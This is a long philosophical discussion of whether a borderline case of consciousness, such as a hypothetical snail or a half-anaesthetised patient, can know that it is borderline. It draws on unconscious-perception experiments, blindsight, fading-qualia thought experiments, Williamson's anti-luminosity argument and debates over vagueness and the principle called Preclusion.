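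We can suppose that the snail meets these conditions, and that its marker's function is to be set only when the snail is a borderline case. The snail would then determinately have a stored belief about its own status, and if the marker is reliable, the belief could be knowledge. The belief need not resemble a sentence. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) defend representationalism against Schwitzgebel partly by pointing out that people store beliefs in various formats.

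### Which knowledge the argument reaches

Hall's argument applies to the occurrent thought "I am a borderline case now", whether a patient or a snail has it, if occurrent thought requires consciousness. It does not apply to the anaesthetist's stored knowledge that she is a borderline case at 9:04.

The difficult case is a stored belief that a being's own monitor keeps up to date. For a patient, the main objection to calling this knowledge is that she could not clearly think it while it was true. That objection seems weak if she can act on the belief. A snail that has never been clearly conscious raises the further question of whether belief itself requires consciousness. On Searle's and Smithies's views, the snail does not determinately have the belief, so it does not determinately know its status in this way. A representationalist who thinks the marker has the right content should say that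 the snail does determinately have the belief, and that it can determinately know from within that it is a borderline case without ever determinately thinking so.

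## Can there be occurrent thought without consciousness?

A borderline snail either is or is not conscious, and Hall first considers the possibility that it is not. In that case, Hall assumes, the snail has no occurrent mental states, so the rhythm in its monitor cannot be the snail's thought about itself. Many psychologists would find this assumption surprising. According to *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, the orthodox view is that people can perceive things unconsciously. Such perception would be occurrent, since perceiving happens at a particular moment, unlike knowing one's own name. *Unconscious mental imagery* extends the point to imagination. Someone who visualises an apple does so deliberately and consciously, but imagery need not be deliberate, since a tune can run through her head against her will. It would therefore be rash to conclude from the apple that all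 imagery must be conscious.

### Stimuli that people say they did not see

Much of the evidence comes from masked priming. An experimenter flashes a word or shape, called the prime, and hides it by showing something else immediately afterwards. The viewer reports seeing no prime, but her response to a later stimulus depends on what the prime was. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* describes one of Anthony Marcel's early experiments, in which the prime was the name of a colour and the later stimulus was a coloured patch. People identified the patch faster when the hidden word named its colour, and more slowly when it named a different one.

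Robert Kentridge describes a version with colours instead of words in *Does unconscious perception really exist?* (2017), by Peters, Kentridge and colleagues. Viewers had to decide whether a ring was green or blue. Just before the ring appeared, a coloured disc flashed where the ring's centre would be, too briefly for them to notice. They answered faster when the disc and the ring were the same colour. Kentridge and his collaborators then changed the apparent lighting between the disc and the ring, as though a shadow had crossed the screen. One ring now sent the same light to the eye as the disc had, while another looked like the disc's surface in shade. The disc sped up responses to the ring that matched its surface, so the viewers' visual systems had apparently estimated the disc's colour rather than only registering the light coming from it.

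Blindsight is more dramatic. People with damage to the primary visual cortex typically have "blind" areas in their visual field. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, describes a patient who is shown a vertical line in his blind area and says he sees nothing. When asked to guess whether the line is vertical or horizontal, he guesses correctly. Some patients can also guess where something is or which way it is moving, and can shape their hands to grasp an object they say they cannot see. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* describes a patient, TN, who walked along a corridor and avoided the obstacles in it.

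### Were the stimuli really unseen?

In the nineteenth century, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow asked people to compare pressures on a finger and to rate their experience from 0 to 3. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues note in *New methods, old questions* (2025) that people did better than chance even when they reported no awareness of a difference. But someone who says she felt or saw nothing may mean only that the experience was too faint to be worth reporting. This is the criterion problem, and it affects blindsight as well as masking.

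A stricter test is to make viewers guess what the prime was. If they do no better than chance but the prime still affects their later responses, they seem to have processed it without seeing it. This test is easy to misapply. Jimenez and colleagues point out that Marcel counted people as unaware if they scored below 60 per cent, when guessing would give 50, and that researchers who applied a stricter standard failed to replicate his results. It is also hard to show statistically that a group is exactly at chance.

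Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, replaced reports of awareness with bets. Each trial had two intervals, only one of which contained a faint masked target, but participants had to identify a target in both. They then bet on the interval in which they thought they had answered correctly. Someone who could identify the target but could not tell which interval to bet on would be perceiving it unconsciously. Peters and Lau found no evidence of this. Whenever participants could identify the target better than chance, they could also bet sensibly, and their confidence matched that of an ideal observer who makes the best use of the available information. The results were nearly identical when participants chose the interval with the more visible target.

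Peters herself concludes only that unconscious perception is harder to produce than the field had realised. Her test also has a gap, because a participant could notice a flicker in one interval and bet on it without consciously seeing the feature she had to identify. Jimenez and colleagues describe an improved version in which both intervals contain a stimulus but only one contains the relevant feature. If people can identify the feature even though the two intervals look equally visible to them, a flicker cannot explain their success.

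Other experiments compare the effects of seen and unseen primes. In some of them, primes that people rated as invisible affected only the faster half of their responses, which took around 550 milliseconds. Visible primes also affected the slower half, at around 700 milliseconds. This difference might indicate a distinct unconscious process, but Jimenez and colleagues note that the primes rated invisible may simply have produced a weaker signal.

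Phillips (2020) argues that every claimed case of unconscious perception faces a dilemma. If the evidence that a person was unaware of something is her own report, she may have had a faint experience she did not mention. If the evidence is that she could not identify the stimulus, it is doubtful that she perceived it, since perhaps only part of her visual system responded to it. *Debate on Unconscious Perception* raises this doubt about blindsight patients. One of them, DB, matches coloured stimuli purely by wavelength, without the allowance for lighting that ordinary colour vision makes. The doubt is weaker for the unseen discs, because their effects did allow for the lighting, but a sceptic could still say that the viewers' visual systems made this allowance without the viewers perceiving anything.

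The dispute over whether unconscious perception exists may never end. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* quotes Merikle and Reingold, two early proponents of unconscious perception, who doubted that anyone could ever prove it exists. But even if it does, these experiments do not refute Hall, whose premise is that only conscious *beings* have occurrent states. A woman who processes a hidden word is still a conscious being, because she is conscious of the screen, the room and the button under her finger.

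The experiments do threaten one defence of the premise, which is that a being with occurrent states must be conscious because every occurrent state is itself conscious. If there is unconscious perception, this defence fails, and Hall has to say that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it belongs to a being that also has conscious ones. This is not absurd. The woman's response to the hidden word might count as mental because it can affect what she consciously thinks, while the same activity in a slice of brain tissue in a dish would only be signalling.

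### Unconscious self-monitoring

The thought "I am a borderline case" is a judgement about oneself, so detecting one's own errors is a closer parallel to it than registering a hidden word. In *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013) flashed a masked digit and asked people to decide quickly whether it was larger or smaller than five. The participants then said whether they had seen the digit and whether they thought they had made a mistake. When they said they had not seen it, they still detected their own errors better than chance. A brain response that normally follows an error within about a tenth of a second was missing on those trials, so Charles and her colleagues proposed that people have a separate, unconscious way of estimating how likely they are to be right.

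A faint glimpse of the digit could also explain this result. Either way, the participants consciously judged whether they had made a mistake, and only the information behind that judgement may have been unconscious. On the first possibility Hall considers, by contrast, the snail has no conscious judgement for its monitor to inform.

### Subjects who may not be conscious at all

Evidence against Hall's premise would have to come from a subject with no consciousness. Block mentions patients of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield who had an epileptic seizure while walking, driving or playing the piano and carried on mechanically, supposedly without any consciousness. Driving requires some response to the road, so if these patients were unconscious, something in them was still registering the road. But they may have been conscious and forgotten it. Searle used the same cases to argue that consciousness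 makes behaviour flexible and creative, since the patients seemed to have lost flexibility and creativity along with consciousness. If only routines survive such a seizure, a defender of Hall can say that these routines are no more thoughts than the snail's digestion is.

In *Inducing Task-Relevant Responses to Speech in the Sleeping Brain*, Kouider, Andrillon and colleagues (2014) had people sort spoken words as they were falling asleep, pressing a button with one hand for animals and the other for objects. Once the participants were asleep, the experimenters kept playing words, including ones they had not used before. The participants stopped pressing the buttons, but scalp recordings showed that their brains were preparing to move the correct hand. A learned link between a sound and a hand could not explain this response to new words, so the sleepers seem to have processed what the words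 meant. They did not remember the words on waking.

*Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli* (Türker, Musat and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 49 people, 27 of them with narcolepsy, during naps. The participants heard real and made-up words and were told to smile at one kind and frown at the other. Their facial muscles responded correctly in most stages of sleep, though people without narcolepsy did not respond reliably in the deepest stage.

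But people can be conscious while asleep. They dream, and even outside the stage of sleep best known for dreams, they often report on waking that something was going through their mind. The participants who forgot the words may still have consciously heard them, just as people forget most of their dreams. Türker and her colleagues also found that responses were more common when brain activity just before the word suggested a more alert state, which is when a sleeper is most likely to be briefly conscious. A response from someone in deep, dreamless sleep would be the strongest evidence against Hall, but the healthy participants did not respond during such sleep.

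No experiment has clearly shown a thought in a wholly unconscious subject, and it is hard to see how one could. Any behaviour that persuades researchers that a sleeper is thinking will also give them some reason to believe she is conscious.

### Does thought depend on experience?

Some philosophers would say that the search is hopeless because nothing without experience could have a thought. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) mentions the view that a state can be about something only if there is phenomenal consciousness, and cites Searle, Horgan and Tienson, Loar and Mendelovici. Searle's version is the argument above that nothing about unconscious neurons makes a belief be about the evening star rather than the morning star.

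The more moderate versions of this view are the most useful to Hall. On these versions, unconscious states can be about things, but only because of their connections to conscious states, much as ink marks mean something only because people read and write them. The woman in the masking experiment could then perceive a hidden word unconsciously, because she also has experiences. If a being had no experiences, its states would have nowhere to get their content from. So if the snail were not conscious, its monitor would not be thinking that the snail is a borderline case.

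Other philosophers, such as Dretske and Tye, explain experience in terms of representation, identifying its felt qualities with certain representational properties. If experience is one kind of representation, there is no obvious reason why a being could not have other kinds without it. This does not show that the snail thinks, since a thermometer also represents the temperature in a thin sense. But to think, the snail might need more complexity, or the right use of its representations, rather than experience.

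Hall could also accept that an unconscious being has thoughts but deny that they amount to knowledge. Marcel describes a thirsty patient with blindsight who does not reach for a glass of water in his blind area. (Block notes that real patients probably could not make out a glass there.) Information from the blind area affects the patient's guesses, but he does not treat it as a reason to act. One might conclude that only conscious states give people reasons, and that a belief based on an unconscious state is therefore unjustified. On this view, the monitor's rhythm could be true and reliable without being knowledge. Smithies, who links rationality to consciousness, goes further and denies that a being without consciousness has beliefs at all.

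Block thinks that the inference from blindsight confuses a lack of experience with a lack of access. The patient has no experience of the water, but information about the water is also unavailable to him for reasoning and for rationally controlling what he says and does. Block calls such availability "access-consciousness", although the concept does not mention experience. The lack of access might fully explain why the patient does not reach for the glass. To separate the two, Block imagines a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt his own guesses and simply finds himself knowing that there is an X in his blind area, with no visual experience of it. It seems natural to say that this patient knows about the X and can use that knowledge.

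The superblindsight case does not refute Hall either, because the patient's thought about the X may itself be conscious, but it weakens the argument from justification. If access is what matters, an unconscious snail could have reasons too, provided that its monitor affects enough of its behavior. A monitor that only keeps the snail in its shell seems closer to ordinary blindsight. A more sophisticated snail might also use the rhythm to decide when to eat and which way to crawl, and it would be less clear what that snail lacked.

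### Do zombies have beliefs about themselves?

A zombie would have as much access to information as we do, but no experience. If you asked one whether it was conscious, it would say yes. Whether it would believe this depends on what belief is. If a belief is an inner state with the right causes and effects, then a zombie falsely believes that it is conscious, because it has states with the same causes and effects as ours. On this view it also has occurrent thoughts, since it can consider the question before it answers. If Smithies is right, it only produces the words and has no belief that could be false.

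The zombie case therefore shows where the dispute lies but does not settle it. Someone who accepts both a functional account of thought and the possibility of zombies has to reject Hall's premise, because a zombie would have occurrent thoughts without being conscious. Rejecting zombies does not automatically save the premise, because even if everything that functions exactly as we do is conscious, a much simpler being might do enough to count as thinking but not enough to count as conscious.

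A zombie is determinately not conscious, so it could not know that it is conscious or that it is a borderline case. A duplicate that might be right about its own status would have to be something between a zombie and a human being.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) describes a series of beings that begins with a man at a basketball game, who sees bright red and yellow uniforms and hears fans shouting. Mogensen calls him Dave. Suppose engineers replace one of Dave's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. They then make another person like Dave with two chips, another with three, and so on until they reach Robot, whose brain is entirely silicon. At every step the parts affect one another in the same way, so everyone in the series behaves exactly as Dave does.

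Chalmers wants to show that Robot is conscious. He supposes that it is not, perhaps because silicon is the wrong material, and asks where in the series consciousness disappears. If it disappears all at once, so that one person has the full colourful experience and the next has nothing, then replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would eliminate a whole field of experience. Chalmers thinks this would require a sudden break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of.

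The alternative is that the experience fades. Someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might see pale pink where Dave sees bright red, and hear a distant rumble instead of a roar. But Joe functions just as Dave does, so he still exclaims at the brilliant uniforms and complains about the noise. If how someone functions determines what he judges, Joe also judges that his experiences are vivid. He would be conscious and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this implausible, because conscious people who are not distracted or irrational can generally judge their own experiences accurately. The mistakes of an unconscious Robot bother him less, since there is "nobody in there to be wrong". He concludes that Robot is probably conscious, though he offers this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof.

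Mogensen replies that Joe's experience need not be faded. Let E be Dave's experience of the game. At the start of the series, the person determinately has E. Towards the middle, it becomes indeterminate whether he has E, but he still determinately has no other experience, such as a faded one. Since he has either E or no experience, it is indeterminate whether he has any experience at all. Near the end, he determinately lacks E and is determinately unconscious. So nobody in the series determinately has a dull experience while insisting that it is bright.

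Consciousness does not suddenly disappear either, if vagueness leaves some sentences neither true nor false. There is then no pair of neighbours of whom it is true to say that this one has E and the next does not. (A supervaluationist still has to accept that there is *some* such pair, although no particular pair is it.)

Mogensen suggests that E could be a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, which would explain why Joe should have either the whole experience or none. The pattern stays the same while the engineers work, but it becomes less and less clear that what has the pattern is a brain. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some point it is unclear whether there is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze statue of anyone else.

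The reply faces a problem if the engineers replace the neurons in a different order. Suppose they start with all the neurons that carry visual information. One would expect Joe to lose his visual experience and keep the rest, which would leave him bizarrely unaware that he had gone blind. Mogensen relies on holism to avoid this result. Holism is the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. On this view, Joe's hearing does not stay determinately conscious once it is indeterminate whether the overall pattern is still one of brain activity.

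Holism is controversial. Victor Lamme thinks that activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. But Mogensen points out that such local activity might not be available for report, so people could be wrong about their own experiences even when they are functioning normally. Chalmers's argument assumes that people who are functioning normally are generally not wrong about their experiences.

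Epistemicists have to accept that E disappears suddenly, since they think that even vague words have sharp boundaries. Mogensen tries to make this seem less strange with the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks". If you write it again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter until there is no sentence left, but the socks it describes stay just as bright for as long as there is a sentence. Joe's experience could similarly present the uniforms as brightly coloured right up until there was no experience.

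### What Joe could know about himself

Suppose someone at the game asks Dave whether he is a borderline case of consciousness. Dave looks at the players and says he is obviously conscious. Joe says the same, and if judging is a matter of how one functions, he also judges it. But if Mogensen is right about the series, Joe is a clear borderline case and his answer is false. Mogensen accepts that Joe might wrongly believe he is determinately conscious. He thinks this is consistent with everything we have observed, because Chalmers's generalisation is about conscious people and we have no uncontroversial borderline cases to generalise from.

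So Joe does not know he is a borderline case, because he thinks he isn't one. This explanation does not depend on Hall's premise. Even if Joe can think perfectly well without being conscious, he has the thoughts Dave would have, and Dave has no reason to think he is a borderline case.

We can change the story so that Joe is right. Suppose a doctor, as a joke, has convinced Dave that half his neurons are now silicon and that this makes him a borderline case. Dave is mistaken. Joe, in the middle of a series that starts from this version of Dave, has the same thought for the same apparent reasons, and he is correct. But everyone else in the series has the thought too, including those who are plainly conscious and those who are plainly not. Joe is right only because of where he happens to be in the series, so his belief looks like a lucky guess rather than knowledge.

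This may seem too strict, because Robot also shares Dave's ordinary judgement that he is conscious, and presumably Dave still knows that he is. But Dave has an experience to base this judgement on, which Robot lacks. Joe has no comparable basis for judging that he is a borderline case, because being one does not feel any particular way.

The snail is in a better position than Joe to detect that it is a borderline case, because its monitor responds to what makes it one, which is how widely its signals spread. Joe is borderline because of what his brain is made of, and nothing in his thinking responds to that. Engineers could give him a sensor that counted his chips and fed into his judgements, but then he would no longer function as Dave does. Whether a borderline being could track its own status by thinking therefore depends partly on what consciousness is. An internal monitor could track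 that status if consciousness depends on how information flows through a system. But if it depends on the system's material, even a being whose thinking is as sophisticated as ours might not know that it is a borderline case.

### Hall's first case without the premise

If unconscious beings can have occurrent thoughts, the first half of Hall's argument fails. Suppose again that the snail is not conscious. Its monitor's rhythm might still be the thought that it is a borderline case. If the rhythm is reliable in the right way, the snail might know this. The shorter version fails at its first line, Δ(K → C), because it is no longer determinate that the snail knows its status only if it is conscious.

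This doesn't show that the snail knows its status, because the rhythm, like the stored marker, may represent only the spread of signals, not consciousness.

Hall could also limit the claim to beings whose thinking depends on consciousness, which may include humans. On global workspace theory, the same brain-wide broadcast makes information conscious and available for reasoning. An anaesthetic that left the broadcast half working might make a patient a borderline case of both consciousness and thinking. But this would support Hall's conclusion only if the two borderlines had to coincide. If thinking requires slightly less broadcast than consciousness does, the patient could determinately think "I am a borderline case" while it is indeterminate whether she is conscious.

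## If the being is conscious but not determinately so, can it still know its status?

Even if Hall is right that a being can know its own status from within only if it is conscious, the snail might still be conscious, though not determinately so. Hall concludes that such a snail does not determinately know that it is a borderline case, but this leaves open whether it knows. A stronger argument is meant to show that it does not. We can assume for now that the snail's status stays the same whether or not the snail thinks about it. Whether the thought could change the status is a separate question.

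### What "borderline whether it knows" means

A hypothetical scale from 0 to 100 measures how widely signals spread through a nervous system. Beings that score below 40 are determinately not conscious, those that score above 60 are determinately conscious, and the snail scores 52.

Suppose first that the epistemicist is right and that consciousness begins at 50. The snail is then conscious, and if the rhythm in its monitor is a reliable thought about its status, it fully knows that it is a borderline case. Whether it knows this is borderline only in the sense that nobody could find out. If consciousness began at 54 instead, a snail with the same rhythm would know nothing about itself.

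For a supervaluationist, 50 and 54 are equally good cutoffs, so Hall's two possibilities are two acceptable descriptions of the same snail.

On both theories, nobody could know that the snail is conscious but not determinately so, because they would have to know that it is conscious, and Preclusion rules that out for any borderline being. This is no reason to dismiss the possibility, since "It is raining and nobody knows that it is" can also be true, although nobody can know it.

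### From "I know" to "I am conscious"

The stronger argument is a reconstruction, not Hall's own. It requires a being that can reflect on its knowledge, so suppose the half-woken patient has read some philosophy. Let C stand for "the patient is conscious" and Kp for "the patient knows that p".

1. K∇C. She knows that she is a borderline case.
2. KK∇C. She knows that she knows this.
3. K(K∇C → C). She knows that she could know it only if she were conscious.
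4. From 2 and 3 she can infer that she is conscious, so she is in a position to know C.
5. By Preclusion, it is not borderline whether she is conscious (¬∇C).
6. But what she knows is true, so by line 1 it is borderline whether she is conscious (∇C).

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so the first three lines cannot all be true. The earlier four-line argument showed only that a borderline being does not *determinately* know its status. This argument is about whether it knows its status, and requires only that the patient know that the link between knowledge and consciousness holds, not that the link be determinate.

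The argument also works if somebody else does the reflecting. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient knows she is a borderline case, and also knows that such knowledge requires consciousness. The doctor can infer that the patient is conscious, which leads to the same contradiction. So if a borderline being does know its status from within, neither it nor anyone else who understands that knowledge requires consciousness can know that it has this knowledge. The same is true of a doctor who doesn't understand the requirement, because she could learn it from a book without changing anything about the patient. She would then be in a position to know that the patient is conscious, which Preclusion rules out.

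If all occurrent thought requires consciousness, and the patient knows this, she also cannot know that she is thinking, because she could then infer that she is conscious. A borderline being might therefore think "I am thinking" and be right, yet not know it, even though Descartes took that thought to be about as certain as knowledge gets. Anyone who finds this result incredible has reason to look for a mistake in the argument.

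### Can she know what she infers?

One could deny that the patient comes to know C by inferring it. Some philosophers think that knowledge does not always extend to what follows from it. In an example of Dretske's, a zoo visitor sees an animal in the zebra enclosure and knows that it is a zebra. It follows that it is not a mule painted with stripes, but she has never checked for paint, so it is doubtful that she knows this.

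Bogardus (2011), in *What certainty teaches*, defends the opposite view for certainty. On this view, someone who can be certain of one thing can also be certain of what it entails, unless their faculties could not, even in principle, make them certain of the entailment or of the simple rule that takes them from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Certainty is stronger than knowledge, and small doubts about many premises can add up to a large doubt about a conclusion, but the patient uses only two premises.

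The zoo example does resemble her situation in one respect. Her evidence, that signals are spreading to a middling extent, fits her being unconscious as well as it fits her being conscious. But if this evidence is too weak for her to know that she is conscious, it seems equally too weak for her to know that she *knows* anything, since knowing requires consciousness. The problem then arises already at line 2, so we need not give up inference as a source of knowledge.

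### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Denying line 2 means accepting that the patient might know her status without knowing that she knows it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that such cases are common. His best-known argument is against luminosity. As Johnson (2021) reports in *Disjunctive Luminosity*, Williamson defines a condition as luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that it obtains, whether or not they actually know it. According to Srinivasan, in *Are We Luminous*, Williamson wants to show that for almost any condition, a normal human could be in it without being in a position to know that she is.

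He starts with a cold morning. You feel freezing at dawn, warm up very slowly, and feel hot by noon. You attend to how cold you feel the whole time, but you notice no change from one millisecond to the next. The argument has two premises:

- If you feel cold at some moment, then you know at that moment that you feel cold. This is what luminosity implies, given that you are paying attention.
- If you know at some moment that you feel cold, then you still feel cold one millisecond later.

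Suppose you feel cold at dawn and hot at noon. By the first premise, you know at dawn that you feel cold. By the second, you still feel cold a millisecond later, so you know it then too. Repeating these steps leads to the false conclusion that you feel cold at noon. Williamson rejects the first premise and keeps the second, because you are almost as confident of feeling cold at the later moment as at the earlier one. If you had stopped feeling cold by then, this confidence would be misplaced, and your nearly identical confidence a millisecond before would be too unreliable to count as knowledge.

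One can also gradually stop knowing something, so the same reasoning suggests that one can know something without being in a position to know that one knows it. Srinivasan mentions critics of this reasoning who deny that knowledge has to be safe from error in nearby cases, and others who accept some such requirement but not the version Williamson needs. *Anti-luminosity* argues that the case of feeling cold does not work, but still gives a counterexample to the claim that whoever knows something knows that she knows it.

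However, one counterexample is not quite enough. For the argument to fail at line 2, that line must be false of *every* borderline being that knows its status and understands the link with consciousness. It would help to explain why these beings always lack the second piece of knowledge.

### Falling asleep

Williamson's argument might show that a being can be conscious without being in a position to know it, if the argument applies to consciousness itself. Suppose a woman is lying awake at 11:00 and is in dreamless sleep by 11:20, 1,200,000 milliseconds later. If consciousness is luminous, then at every millisecond when she is conscious, she is in a position to know it. If knowing it at one millisecond requires being conscious at the next, she must still be conscious at 11:20. She isn't, so at some point she must have been conscious without being in a position to know it.

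This version has a practical problem, since people who keep checking whether they are still awake tend to stay awake. Williamson could reply that being in a position to know does not require checking.

More seriously, the second premise has lost its support. On the cold morning, the person is still confident that she feels cold just after she has stopped feeling it. But on Hall's view, the woman who loses consciousness no longer has any occurrent states, so she isn't judging anything, and there is no mistaken judgement a millisecond later to make her earlier one unreliable.

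Berker (2008) raises a general objection of this kind in *Luminosity Regained*, arguing that Williamson's argument succeeds only if one's beliefs about a condition can radically fail to match it, even in the limit of ideal reflection. No serious defender of luminosity would grant this about feeling cold, because they typically think that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are bound together. One can doubt that connection for cold, since it seems possible to be slightly wrong about how cold one feels. It is harder to doubt for consciousness if Hall's premise is true, because anyone who occurrently judges "I am conscious" must then be right.

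Williamson's defenders usually answer objections like Berker's by moving from belief to degrees of confidence. Even if someone stops believing that she is cold exactly when she stops being cold, she may remain fairly confident of it for a moment longer, and this may be enough to prevent her from knowing it just before she stops being cold. This answer works for the sleeper only if confidence can outlast consciousness. Perhaps it can, if the brain goes on representing "I am awake" for a few milliseconds after experience has ended and this representation counts as a judgement. But then occurrent mental states can exist without consciousness, and Hall's premise is false. A philosopher who wants to use Williamson's argument against the luminosity of consciousness therefore has trouble keeping Hall's premise, on which the patient's inference in line 3 depends.

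Bogardus describes another way in which a judgement might fail to match experience. On many theories, introspection is a causal process in which an experience produces, after some time, a belief about itself. Any such process can go wrong. Bogardus imagines a neurosurgeon who interferes with it, so that a person in severe pain believes she is in none. He thinks it absurd that we could be this wrong about our own pain, and concludes that people are not made of parts at all. Most philosophers would rather accept some risk of error. But the risk is smaller for "I am conscious" than for "I am in pain", because the first judgement, if it is itself conscious, is true even if the experience that prompted it has ended.

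This shows at most that nobody can wrongly judge that she is conscious, not that she can make the judgement whenever it is true. A drowsy woman with a last dim image of the beach may be past forming any judgements about herself, and an ordinary snail may never have formed one. So consciousness may still not be luminous, since a being could be conscious without being in a position to know it.

The patient, however, can form judgements. Suppose that consciousness begins at 50, and that she scores 52 and judges "I know that I am a borderline case." If she had scored 49, she would not have known anything from within, but on Hall's premise she would not have judged anything either. If she had scored 55, she would have made the same judgement and been right. Her judgement that she knows her status therefore seems no less safe from error than her judgement that she is a borderline case. If safety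 from error is what makes the latter knowledge, the former should be knowledge too. She would then know that she knows her status, which leads back to the contradiction.

She can still say that the argument itself proves line 2 false. But the usual explanation for why people fail to know that they know does not fit her, so Preclusion looks less secure.

### Does being borderline really exclude knowledge?

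Epistemicists explain Preclusion by saying that a true judgment about a borderline case is true only by luck. But as we have just seen, the patient who judges "I am conscious" could not easily have judged it falsely, so this explanation does not apply to that judgment.

Williamson can also appeal to a second kind of luck, which concerns words. If English speakers had used "conscious" slightly differently, the word might have applied only from 54 upwards. The patient would still have produced the sentence "I am conscious", but it would have been false. Williamson thinks that being this close to error also prevents knowledge. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for the sake of argument that vague words have sharp cut-offs, but argue that his explanation of why we cannot locate them is unsatisfactory. The explanation is also harder to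 apply to the snail, which has no words, so one would have to say instead that its concept of consciousness could easily have had a slightly different boundary.

Supervaluationists do not need to appeal to luck, because they can say that knowledge requires determinate truth. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, thinks that this requirement is too strong. He imagines someone who can see that a glass is between 60 and 70 per cent full. If you ask her whether it is at least 65 per cent full, she should say "I don't know." If you ask her whether it is *pretty* full, she will not want to say yes or no, because either answer would give you the wrong idea about how much water there is. "I don't know" would also be misleading, because you would think that she could not see the glass very well, when in fact she can. More information would not help her answer.

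Dorr argues against Preclusion by combining this with classical logic. The glass is either pretty full or not pretty full, and if Preclusion is true, no human being can know which. Dorr finds this repugnant to common sense and gives examples that sound worse. Each person has a mass to the nearest gram, but if it is indeterminate which particles belong to a person, Preclusion implies that we can never know that mass, however accurately we weigh her. Epistemicists happily accept such results, and Dorr admits that his examples won't persuade them. In a handout, *Williamson on Epistemicism* (2005), he points out that Williamson starts from the premise that we know neither that a man is thin nor that he isn't, and concludes that we are ignorant of something, without considering whether to reject that premise.

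One might instead give up the classical law that the glass is pretty full or it isn't, since sentences of this form can sound odd in borderline cases. For example, it sounds odd to say that Arcturus, a reddish-orange star, is "either red or orange". Dorr concludes that this sentence is nevertheless true, because we would happily say that every star with a surface temperature between 3,000 and 5,000 kelvins is red or orange, and Arcturus is one of these stars. He thinks we avoid the sentence because it invites the question "Which?", to which we have no good answer.

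Dorr refuses to assert Preclusion, but he does not say that people know the answers to borderline questions. He instead accepts the weaker principle that if it is indeterminate whether p, nobody *determinately* knows that p. On his view, it is indeterminate whether the woman knows that the glass is pretty full, and also indeterminate whether she knows that it isn't.

With only the weaker principle, the argument about the patient no longer reaches a contradiction. She may infer from lines 2 and 3, and perhaps know, that she is conscious, as long as she does not determinately know it. This leaves only Hall's original conclusion that she does not determinately know her status. The corollary is weaker too, since others may know that she knows but cannot determinately know that she does.

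Dorr's argument about glasses seems less convincing when applied to other people's consciousness. A doctor can say of a patient, "She is either conscious or not, but nobody can know which," without sounding absurd, because we are used to the idea that other minds are hidden from us. The claim sounds much stranger in the first person. If I am conscious, it is hard to believe that I could attend to the matter as carefully as possible and still be unable to know. Dorr's intuition is therefore strongest in the first-person case, which is the one that matters here. But the intuition comes partly from the thought that consciousness is always obvious to its owner, and believers in borderline consciousness have to be suspicious of that thought anyway.

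### Curtains that more or less look red

Crispin Wright also gives up Preclusion, for a reason closer to self-knowledge. Williams (2025), in *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries*, illustrates Wright's puzzle with curtains. It can be borderline whether the curtains look red to me right now. I am sober, the light is good, and I have plenty of time, so if they look red to me, I can presumably know it. But if it is borderline, Preclusion implies that I cannot know it. It follows that they do not look red to me. If I can know all these premises, I can also know this conclusion, but Preclusion implies that I cannot know that either.

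The same puzzle arises for consciousness if we suppose that a conscious patient can always know that she is conscious. If she is a borderline case, she cannot know that she is conscious, so she is not conscious. But then anyone who knew the premises could know that she was not conscious, which contradicts Preclusion. Believers in borderline consciousness can deny that she would always know, because a half-woken patient is not in ideal conditions for judging, but this is harder to say about a sober man looking at his curtains.

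On Wright's view, a borderline case invites a tentative opinion. If you tentatively think the curtains look red and someone else tentatively thinks they don't, neither of you has necessarily made a mistake, and nobody can say that your opinion isn't knowledge. Williams replies that the puzzle returns for *confident* knowledge, such as my knowledge that there are hands in front of me. Even if borderline cases permit tentative knowledge, they seem to exclude the confident kind. If so, the patient's six lines also return, with "confidently knows" replacing "knows" throughout. Wright's proposal would then allow her only tentative knowledge that she knows her status.

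### When the knower's own mind is vague

David Barnett's 2011 objection to Preclusion is particularly relevant to borderline beings because it depends on vagueness in the mind of the knower. Christian Lee (not the Lee of *Degrees of Consciousness*) discusses it in *Excluded Knowledge* (2016). In the example, the correct use of the word "bald*" depends on how things seem to competent speakers. Sophie is looking at Harry, and it is vague whether he seems bald* to her. Suppose he does, and nothing seems to her to count against it. Then Harry may well be bald*, and Sophie may well know it, although it is vague whether he is and whether she knows.

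Lee replies that a competent speaker who considers a borderline case is ambivalent. She is drawn both to say that Harry is bald and to say that he isn't, and nobody knows something while being ambivalent about it. Ambivalence differs from ordinary uncertainty, as MacFarlane illustrates in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* with an idea of Stephen Schiffer's. If you half expect one fair coin to land heads and half expect another to land tails, your confidence that both will happen should be only one quarter. But if one coin is borderline shiny and the other borderline old, it does not seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second is old.

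Ambivalence may well explain why nobody knows whether Harry is bald, but it is less obvious that it explains why a borderline being could not know that it is conscious. Being pulled both ways is itself an occurrent state, so a borderline being does not determinately have it. If the being is conscious, perhaps because it has a slight ache, it is unclear why anything would incline it to think otherwise. The being need not feel ambivalent, even if an outside observer who assessed its nervous system might.

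Lee also denies that a borderline case of its seeming to someone that p can justify a belief well enough for knowledge. All the snail's seemings are borderline in this way, so it could not know that it was a borderline case, but it also could not know from its senses that there was lettuce ahead. If the state really is a seeming, though not determinately one, it is unclear why it should justify a belief less than any other seeming does. An epistemicist in particular would have to explain why a being that scores 52 cannot learn about the world from its experience when one that scores 62 can learn from a very similar experience.

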